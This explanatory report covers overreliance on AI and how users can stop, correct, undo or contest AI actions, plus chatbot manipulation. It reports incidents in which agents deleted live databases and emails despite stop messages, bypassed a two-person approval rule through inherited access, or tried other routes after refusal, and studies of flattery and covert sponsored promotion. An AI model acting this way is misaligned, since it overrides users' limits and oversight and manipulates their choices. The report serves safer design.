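**Explanations.** In many experiments, people did not catch more errors when the AI gave its reasons, and the explanations made them more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this happens in tasks where the explanation saves no work. For example, people who had to answer a question about a passage could read the passage in about the time it took to read the AI's explanation.

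Results with Schemmer's measures are similar. *Explain To Decide* describes a study in which explanations affected relative AI reliance (how often people took up good advice) but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance (how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong). Fuller explanations may not help either. *Verification Without Distrust* cites work on clinical decision support in which they increased both trust and overreliance.

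An explanation is most likely to help when it points to something the user can check quickly, such as a line in a contract or a step in a calculation. A paragraph of plausible reasoning is less likely to help, because the user has to take that on trust too.

**Confidence displays.** Another approach is to show users the AI's confidence in its answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a blood pressure medicine. Half of the answers contained errors that could matter. For example, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw a label for high or low confidence, some saw a percentage, and others saw sources or nothing extra.

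On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Even the low-confidence average was above the midpoint of the scale. The display had about the same effect whether the answer was right or wrong, so showing high confidence makes a false answer more believable.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the experiment did not test a display that people had learned to rely on. An accurate display could work better once users had time to learn that it was accurate. But the small effect is a reason not to expect too much from the label alone.

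People interpret "85 per cent confident" in different ways. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. A display meant to encourage checking would therefore discourage her from doing it. "About 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong" is clearer, provided the company has measured that error rate.

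Marking the doubtful parts of an answer is more precise than giving the whole answer one score, because it shows users which parts to check. But Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance and also led people to reject correct answers more often.

### Source links

Sources are more promising than confidence scores because users can inspect them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at telling when they could rely on an answer, although some overreliance remained. Other studies they review found that people often leave the links unopened. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would probably not do the extra work if she were in a rush.

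A citation that users don't check can be worse than no citation. According to *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post on trust in generative AI, Li and Aral found that citations made people trust AI content more even when the citations were incorrect or invented. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that citations can increase trust when the support is weak. The false citations in the Lacey brief probably had the same effect, since they looked like research already done.

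The best remedy is to make answers easier to check. A short extract beside a claim lets users compare the two in seconds, whereas a link to a 60-page report leaves them to find the relevant sentence. Warren's interviewees preferred extracts for this reason, and earlier research found that people engaged more with evidence when it appeared within the answer. Software should copy the extract directly from the source, because an extract written by the AI may contain the same mistake as the answer. Users also need to see when the system has found no support for a claim.

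Yazan found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while those who used traditional web search were not. People who ask several AIs may also differ in other ways from those who don't. The finding seems to contradict the GLAT question in which asking another AI to summarise a paper is a wrong answer. But a second AI can reveal a disagreement without showing which answer is right, and two AIs that agree may share an error. When a fact matters, asking a second AI can quickly show that it needs checking, but the original source is still the better way to check it.

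### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing makes users pause or commit to their own answer before they can accept the AI's. For example, a doctor might have to enter a diagnosis before the system reveals its own. The idea is to interrupt automatic acceptance rather than add information that people may ignore.

The original experiment on AI-assisted decisions found that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, reduced overreliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people rely less on correct predictions, and that participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A provider that chooses its design by user satisfaction could therefore reject the design that protects users most.

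Forcing does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may well need the help most. Poonsiriwong and colleagues themselves found no clear benefit from forcing against manipulative chatbots.

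One explanation is that forcing people to stop does not give them a way to find the error. Someone who cannot judge the risk of violence without the AI still cannot do so after a 30-second delay. Forcing users to stop should work better for tasks they can do reasonably well alone but tend to hand to the AI because that is easier.

Schemmer's measures can be used to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. In the invented example, suppose that forcing raises relative self-reliance from 55 to 75 per cent and lowers relative AI reliance from 70 to 55 per cent. Users then keep 30 of their 40 correct answers, eight more than before, but accept only 55 of the AI's 100 useful corrections, 15 fewer than before. Overall, they make seven more mistakes.

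Forcing still reduces overall harm here if giving up a correct answer does more than about 1.9 times (15/8) as much harm as missing a useful correction. That may be true when the AI suggests stopping a treatment that the patient needs, but it is unlikely when the AI suggests a better title for a report. A company can also limit forcing to the few decisions where errors are serious, which saves time and makes users less likely to learn to click through without thinking.

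### Handing over personal judgments

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or whether they were unfair to a sister, have no answer a tester could mark as correct. Schemmer's measures do not work for these questions, but researchers can still study whether people follow the advice and whether they know how often they ask for it.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked about hobbies or interests. The researchers told participants that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution. An enlarged version of the trial, from August 2026, covers 6,474 people and three models. The Japanese website Studio Pahoo (2026) summarises its results in *AIに人生相談した結果？*.

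Two to three weeks later, 75 to 79 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 55.4 per cent said they had followed suggestions from their conversation. People were somewhat less likely to follow high-stakes advice, but more than 65 per cent still did. Well-being rose briefly in both groups after the conversation, then returned to its earlier level, with no lasting advantage for those who had sought advice.

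These people were not necessarily overrelying on the chatbot, because a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them and much of the advice may have been worth following. The figures are also self-reported. Still, the trial shows that people can follow advice at very high rates even when warned to be cautious. In the earlier version, with 2,302 people, giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, so a service that remembers its users may have slightly more influence over them.

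People may not realise how often they ask AI to make judgments for them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude over almost four years. They distinguished requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help in reaching one, such as asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair.

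Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked the ways they used AI for personal matters. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own reasoning and underestimate how often they asked for verdicts. After seeing the results, one participant asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

Among the same individuals, requests for a verdict also grew over time as a share of personal questions, but not as a share of all messages. The sample is small, and everyone in it already used AI for personal matters. A language model sorted the messages, and participants may have understood the categories differently. But 92 per cent agreed that the report accurately reflected their use, so the mismatch is less likely to be only a matter of wording.

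A user who wants to keep the decision can ask for three ways of looking at a problem instead of the right one, or write down a preference before asking. Providers have more influence because they shape every reply. Cheng and colleagues also examined a three-week trial with 1,015 people, in which users asked for verdicts in 4.4 per cent of messages to a balanced chatbot, 5.4 per cent to a flattering one and 5.5 per cent to one that contradicted them. The differences are small, but they suggest that a chatbot's manner affects how often people ask it to judge for them.

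A provider could also watch for severe dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists signs such as telling the AI that its judgment is better than one's own and deferring to it on several major parts of life, including parenting, money and relationships. Looking for these signs means analysing some of the most private conversations people have, so users should be able to refuse, and the provider should keep the results away from advertising and sales.

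A less intrusive option is to let users request a report like the one in Cheng's study. After reading their reports, 19 of the 52 participants said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, while 25 thought their overall use of AI was about right. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's behavior changed. A provider that offers such reports should compare the questions users ask several weeks after reading one with those of similar users who have not yet received one.

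## Giving users control: stopping, correcting and contesting

A customer who sees that an AI agent is about to pay the wrong person needs a way to stop the payment or, if the money has gone, to get it back. Some controls work before the AI acts, some while it is acting and some afterwards.

The University of Tokyo's airport guide robot, another fictional case, combines all three. The robot chooses a language, approaches a traveller, holds a conversation, works out the destination and leads the way. The airport expects each of the five steps to go right 75 per cent of the time. If the steps failed independently, about 24 per cent of trips would go right without a correction, so the design relies heavily on travellers to correct the robot.

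The robot shows the destination as text before it sets off, and a traveller who sees a mistake can correct it by speaking again. If someone keeps making corrections, the robot alerts support staff, who can take over remotely. This is useful for people who would not think to ask for help. If the robot heads for a restricted area, staff can change its route or stop it. If it injures someone, the airport treats them, investigates and pays compensation.

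The list of duties includes an emergency stop for travellers, but the detailed plan for restricted areas provides one only for staff. This inconsistency needs to be settled before launch, because the person walking behind the robot may be the first to see a danger and have no way to stop the robot.

### Grading controllability

Car makers have a formal way to describe how much a person can do about a failure. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades each dangerous failure by how many drivers or other people in traffic could avoid the harm:

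| Grade | Meaning | Share who can usually avoid harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | The radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | The seat moves while the car is being driven |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | The headlights fail on an unlit road |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | The brakes fail |

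Engineers combine this grade with two others, one for how severe the injuries could be and one for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. The result determines how rigorous the development must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. For a potentially fatal failure in a common driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

AI services can borrow the principle that the less users can do about a failure, the more the provider must do to prevent it. They can also borrow the practice of rating each failure in a specific situation instead of rating the whole product. If a shopping agent puts the wrong item in the basket, the failure might be rated C1, because the customer will see it at the checkout. If the agent buys the wrong item overnight and the shop doesn't accept returns, the failure would be rated C3.

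The percentages are harder to apply to AI. Drivers have licences, are supposed to be watching the road and often feel a failure at once, whereas a chatbot's user may be looking at something else and the error may be invisible. The number of people exposed also differs, and if 100,000 users meet the same failure, a C1 grade could still leave up to 1,000 unable to avoid harm. An affected person without access to the controls, such as a job applicant, belongs in C3 however capable they are.

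### The time test

A control also has to work fast enough. Users must notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the effect becomes irreversible:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the effect is irreversible*

Suppose an AI agent prepares a payment to the wrong account (the figures are invented). The customer takes 12 seconds to notice, 8 to decide and 5 to cancel, or 25 seconds in all. If the bank sends the payment after 10 seconds, the customer can't stop it in time, however prominent the cancel button is. Holding the payment for 30 minutes would give the customer ample time to use the same button.

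The time to act must include any delay before the system carries out the user's command. The provider should also apply the test to slow users. Even if the average is 25 seconds, a customer in a meeting may not see the message for an hour, and then the 30-minute hold is too short. A longer hold would help but would also delay urgent payments, so a bank might use it only for large sums and new recipients.

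Some AI failures take effect before people can stop them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and chatbots. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 60 of the incidents, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved systems working largely on their own. The incidents came from public databases, so these counts don't show how often such failures happen.

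Where people cannot intervene in time to stop an AI's action, the provider has to slow the action down, make it reversible or prevent the AI from taking it.

### Before the AI acts

The simplest control is to avoid the AI. In the University of Tokyo's unstaffed convenience shop, cameras identify what customers pick up and a screen shows the bill. If the system loses track of someone, staff speak to them remotely and direct them to an ordinary self-checkout. If the AI's accuracy drops and retraining would take too long, employees run the shop by hand.

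The fictional company chose its accuracy target by asking how many failures people could handle. It expects 1,200 customers a day and can deal with problems for about 80 of them, so the AI must be right for the other 1,120, or 93.3 per cent. This is a sensible method that other services could copy, although a daily total doesn't show whether many problems arrive at once. The team might cope with 80 problems spread over 24 hours but be overwhelmed by 20 in ten minutes.

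A manual alternative also has to be a realistic choice. If an AI answers the phone in one minute and a person answers in 50, few callers have time to opt out. An assessor should compare the waiting time, price and result of both routes, and should check that staff still know how to do the work without the AI.

**Setting limits.** Users can also tell an AI agent in advance what it may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that this protected users less than asking them about every action. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another had an AI reviewer, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information,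 deleting things and reading private data.

The share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than with the AI reviewer. This was mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, users had personally approved 133. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

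The experiment suggests that a provider shouldn't count an "ask" rule as a limit. For actions that almost nobody wants, such as emptying a bank account, the provider could make "never" the default and let users change it. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that rules in general are a bad idea.

Even a firm rule may not cover what the user thinks it covers. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed, but the user could not see what it applied to or which part of the agent enforced it. For example, one person's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with a particular tool. The agent edited files another way, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

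In five other episodes, people relied on a written instruction as though software enforced it, but a language model may misunderstand such an instruction or fail to follow it. Only three episodes involved a true control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one of these, the user had written 14 rules against dangerous commands and checked that they were active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the project's version history twice.

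Yan chose well-documented episodes and coded them alone, so the split between 17 and three may not hold elsewhere. The practical advice is still sound. When people hand over a task, the service should show which limits software enforces, what they cover and what could switch them off. It should also display a request such as "Please don't delete anything" differently from a software block on deletion.

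Safeguards that require a second person's approval can fail too. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes because it had inherited an engineer's access. The agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An agent should have its own, narrower permissions that expire when the task ends.

### While the AI is acting

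Many agents ask for permission before each risky step. This gives users the final say in principle, but people soon learn to click "approve".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

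An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding the testers as a second line of defence would have raised the total only to about 90 per cent.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also knew they were in a study, although not what it measured, and had no project of their own at stake. People may be more careful with their own files. But the decline with repetition fits what happens elsewhere. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, in some cases for good reasons.

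The people in Yan's simulated day did much better. Those using rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreach, which puts the group asked to approve each action at roughly 60 per cent. Participants saw only 18 prompts, written for non-specialists, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A programmer might see a hundred technical commands, only one of them bad. This suggests that approval works best when prompts are few and easy to understand, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

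Poor permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by AI agents. Problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. For example, approving a command to run an ordinary-looking setup script can authorise anything hidden in the script.

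Users may have few better options than constant prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) looked at five commercial agents and found that the only alternative was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

An AI agent can ask users fewer and better questions by seeking approval for its plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Agents can depart from a plan, so the service still needs a separate check on irreversible steps.

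*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action. The difference might look like this:

| Weak prompt | Clearer prompt |
|---|---|
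| Allow this action? | Delete 214 emails from 2023? You can restore them for 30 days. |
| Run setup.py? | Run a script that can change any file in this folder? There is no backup. |
| Continue with payment? | Send £480 to a new recipient, J. Moore? You can cancel until 15:40. |

The same study warns that an agent may try another way to do the same thing after a user refuses permission. Someone who refuses one way of sharing a file may mean that the agent must not share it at all, so the permission prompt should let them refuse the outcome as well as the specific command.

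**Stopping.** Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports this pattern from a study by Anthropic. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

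People who don't have to click through prompts have more time to watch the work, which could be a good use of their attention. But watching protects them only from failures that unfold slowly enough for them to step in. None of the reports on the 30 episodes that Yan studied describes anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and 16 describe people noticing it only after the damage.

A stop control also has to work. Wang and colleagues describe a user who watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and shut the program down. Stop commands sent as chat messages depend on the agent reading and obeying them. A stop control should instead cut off the agent's access directly, and it should be available on every device where people can start a task.

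In Yan's episodes, the user's intervention fully contained the problem in only six of 30. One user typed "STOP" and the agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. After a stop, the service should take no new action and list which actions it has finished, which it has cancelled and which have an unclear outcome. Without that list, the user may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

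### Correcting the AI

Some controls work technically but have little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox, tested four ways to tell YouTube that a video is unwelcome. It used data from 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension. When they rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of the four signals or, for a comparison group, none. The researchers measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

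| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective of YouTube's controls left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend these buttons to remove whole topics, because that could trap people in an echo chamber. That's reasonable, but someone who clicks "Not interested" on a dieting video probably expects to see fewer videos about dieting. If the button removes only that video, the label should make that clear. Better still, YouTube could add a second button that removes the topic.

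Providers still have reason to keep weak controls. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that a little control can persuade people to use a good algorithm. Participants forecast students' maths test scores, choosing between a statistical model and their own judgment, and earned more for accurate forecasts.

When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it. The share was 73 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points, and 76 per cent when they could change ten of the 20 forecasts. In a further experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate overall, mainly because more of them used the model.

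A cap on how far users can adjust a score would also have reduced the damage done by Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who overturned many correct recommendations. But the cap should not apply to serious errors. A doctor who sees that a recommended dose is ten times too high must be able to reject it entirely.

These results also mean that user satisfaction is weak evidence that a control works. If people are content with very little influence, a provider could please them with a slider that changes almost nothing. An assessor should use the control and measure what changes, as Mozilla did.

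Users can also cheat by making false corrections. In the unstaffed shop, customers correct the bill on the screen before paying, so a dishonest customer could remove items they are taking home. The University of Tokyo team's answer is to warn customers that the shop may bill them later, keep records and look for suspicious patterns. That seems fairer than making corrections difficult for everyone. The shop should also check for mistakes in the customer's favour, since few customers will report them.

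### Undoing what the AI has done

Undo is harder to offer for a sent email than for an edited paragraph, because the recipient may already have read the email. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed work on agent systems and found only two examples that clearly described recovery or rollback. Many systems could retry a failed task, but retrying can make matters worse after the agent has sent a message or cancelled a booking. Restoring a saved copy of the user's files doesn't reverse those effects either.

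Actions therefore have to be made reversible before the agent takes them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that wiped an entire section of a user's disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The provider could have given the agent a command that only moves files to the bin. Delaying payments and emails similarly lets the user cancel them before they go out.

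Agents can harm people who have no access to an undo button. In one incident from the same collection, an agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed another person from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The agent's user could do nothing about it, and the person who lost the place may not have known why. A booking system that accepts agents should therefore keep its own record of changes and let its staff reverse them.

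Restoring an earlier state can also leave users unsure what is current. In one of Yan's cases, a user finished a task, restarted the program and found an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. They didn't press it, because it might have repeated work with real effects. The service should show exactly what such a button will restore and repeat before anyone clicks it.

### Contesting a decision

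When users cannot reverse an outcome themselves, they need someone who can. The same is true of affected persons, who often have no other control. In the EU, they have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act:

| Rule | What it provides | Main limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from fully automated decisions and, where these are allowed, usually a human review | The decision must be solely automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect | May 2018 |
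| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can oversee, override and stop | The controls are for the people overseeing the system, not for applicants or customers | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | It gives no right to have the decision changed | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text, with doubts described below |

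Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

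The word "solely" excludes many cases. If a recruiter weighs the AI's verdict before rejecting an applicant, Article 22 doesn't apply. But a recruiter who approves every verdict without looking adds little to an automated decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company that relies on human review to avoid Article 22 should therefore be able to show that its reviewers have time to disagree with the AI's verdicts and sometimes do.

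Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output and stop them safely. It also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on machines. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties to the dates in the table. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore keep using an older recruitment system without Article 14 ever applying to it.

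Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including many used in recruitment and credit. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could help the rejected applicant whom Article 22 leaves out.

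It is not entirely clear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and the amendment's list of postponed provisions doesn't include Article 86. But the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems could also prevent the right from applying. An applicant can ask for an explanation now, and a responsible employer would provide one, but a reluctant employer would have arguments for refusing.

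### How many people appeal

Good figures on appeals against AI decisions are scarce because few organisations record which decisions were automated. American health insurance is a useful comparison. Insurers use algorithms in some decisions, but the published totals don't separate these from decisions by staff.

In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage, private insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, according to a 2025 report by the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the ones they reconsidered. KFF also found that customers who bought insurance through the marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims that year. Insurers reversed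 44 per cent of the refusals that customers appealed against.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all Medicare Advantage refusals that were wrong is probably lower than the four in five reversed on appeal. But if only one in ten of the refusals nobody appealed was wrong, that would still be about 280,000, almost as many as the roughly 300,000 that insurers reversed. An organisation should therefore review a random sample of uncontested decisions. If many appeals succeed for the same reason, it should also reopen similar cases without waiting for complaints.

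A person can have a right to appeal and still be unable to make a case. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes several ways this happens. People may not know the reason for a decision, may receive an explanation but no evidence, may have nowhere to appeal, or may face a reviewer with no clear standards. Among the observable cases, access to evidence was strongly associated with success. This doesn't prove that the evidence caused the success, since people with lawyers are more likely both to have evidence and to succeed.

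*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes what people should receive to help them contest a decision. In the loan case, the applicant would see the information the bank used about them, which could reveal an error such as a wrong income. They could add facts the bank had not considered and try a limited number of different inputs to see what changes the result. They would also learn whether other models, equally accurate overall, would have approved the loan. If so, the refusal depended partly on the bank's arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a human to review the decision.

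Giving out all this has drawbacks. Some applicants would use the test inputs to learn how to game the system, which is one reason to limit the number of inputs. A simpler start is to put a reference number on every decision and agent action, so that a complainant can identify it and staff can find the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that people outside the system need notice and an identifier to locate what they want to contest.

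A complaints desk needs the power to change the outcome, and should not send the case back to the same AI. It also needs to correct the underlying record, or the mistake may return. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the false statements, but they reappeared after three days.

### Testing a control with real users

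A test should begin with one specific failure, such as a payment to the wrong person, and how long users have before it becomes irreversible. The provider should then recruit people like its customers, including those likely to have the most difficulty, and let them use their own phones in their usual surroundings. In a quiet laboratory, they would notice the failure sooner than they would in everyday use.

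The testers plant the failure without warning, using a copy of the service or the company's own money. For some participants, they should plant it late in the session, after many routine prompts, because attention may have fallen. Participants must agree beforehand to a study that includes faults, and learn afterwards which ones the testers planted.

Each stage needs its own count. Suppose 60 customers use a payment agent with a 30-minute hold (the figures are invented):

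| Invented result | Customers |
|---|---|
| Saw the wrong payment within 30 minutes | 45 |
| Tried to cancel it | 42 |
| Succeeded in stopping it | 39 |
| Stopped it and knew that they had | 30 |

The control worked for 39 of 60 people, or 65 per cent, with a plausible range of about 53 to 77 per cent. That rates as C3 on the car industry's scale. The most common failure came at the start, when 15 people saw nothing in time, so a better alert or a longer hold would help more than a bigger cancel button. Nine people stopped the payment without realising it and needed a clear confirmation.

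The testers should include some correct payments so they can count false alarms, as in a test of literacy training. They should then ask each participant to undo a completed action and compare what the service restored with what the participant believes it restored.

Passing takes more people than many companies expect. Under ISO 26262's guidance on tests with drivers, 20 successes out of 20 support a controllability of 85 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A claim of 90 per cent requires 29 out of 29, because if the true rate were only 90 per cent, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. If one person fails, the company needs at least 46 participants to support the same claim. A claim of 99 per cent requires 299 people with no failures. For most services, it is therefore cheaper to make the action reversible than to prove that nearly everyone can stop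 it.

The complaint route needs its own test. Testers can submit complaints about known errors, some as customers and some as affected people without an account, and record how long each takes, whether a person with authority reads it and whether the correction lasts. A few complaints should contest correct decisions, to check that reviewers don't grant every complaint. The provider should repeat both tests whenever it gives the AI new powers or makes it faster, because users may no longer have enough time to use the controls.

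## Preparing users to resist manipulative chatbots

Stop buttons and appeals help people who want a different outcome. But if a chatbot has talked someone into a bad purchase, they may see no reason to cancel it and may defend the choice if a friend questions it. These users need protection earlier, while the conversation is still shaping what they want.

A single friendly paragraph can mix honest persuasion with manipulation, which makes the manipulation hard to spot. Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, adds that a chatbot can change tactics when an argument fails and keep looking for one that works.

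### Flattery, false intimacy and hidden promotion

Web designers use the term "dark pattern" for tricks such as a hidden opt-out. In a chatbot, a dark pattern is conversational behavior that steers users against their interests. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts this behavior into five groups: distorting what users believe, keeping them talking, steering their choices, drawing out private information, and obscuring where an answer comes from. A company may build in a dark pattern to sell more, but one can also emerge by accident, for example if training rewards a model for agreeing with people.

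Shi and colleagues had 34 people compare a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of eleven scenarios. Participants readily objected to false authority, sexualised role-play and intrusions on their privacy. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which look like normal chatbot behaviour. A smaller group recognised a dark pattern but accepted it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. People probably notice less in everyday use, since they have no neutral reply to compare with.

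Poonsiriwong and colleagues built several of these tactics into a test chatbot that helped people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot flattered users by praising their instincts just before making a suggestion. It created false intimacy by claiming a memory it could not have, such as the smell of fresh bread. It covertly promoted one hotel by describing it warmly over several sentences and its rival in a single flat sentence.

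Participants accepted 77 per cent of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4 per cent of the flattering messages as manipulative. They flagged false intimacy most often, at 14 per cent, yet accepted 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with it. These figures cover all 150 participants, most of whom had some form of protection.

### Advertising labels in chat

Advertising gives companies a motive to promote products covertly. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought ads to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

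In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if the chatbot itself did the selling. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly treated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

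| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

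The detection score was the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero, because only 22.3 per cent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it was promoting.

People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, but moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The five models tested were about equally persuasive. They praised the sponsored books almost every time, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot had raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Shoppers can discount gushing praise more easily than they can notice flat descriptions of the alternatives.

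The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even if the estimate is right, the labels removed only about a sixth of the 34 points that persuasion had added.

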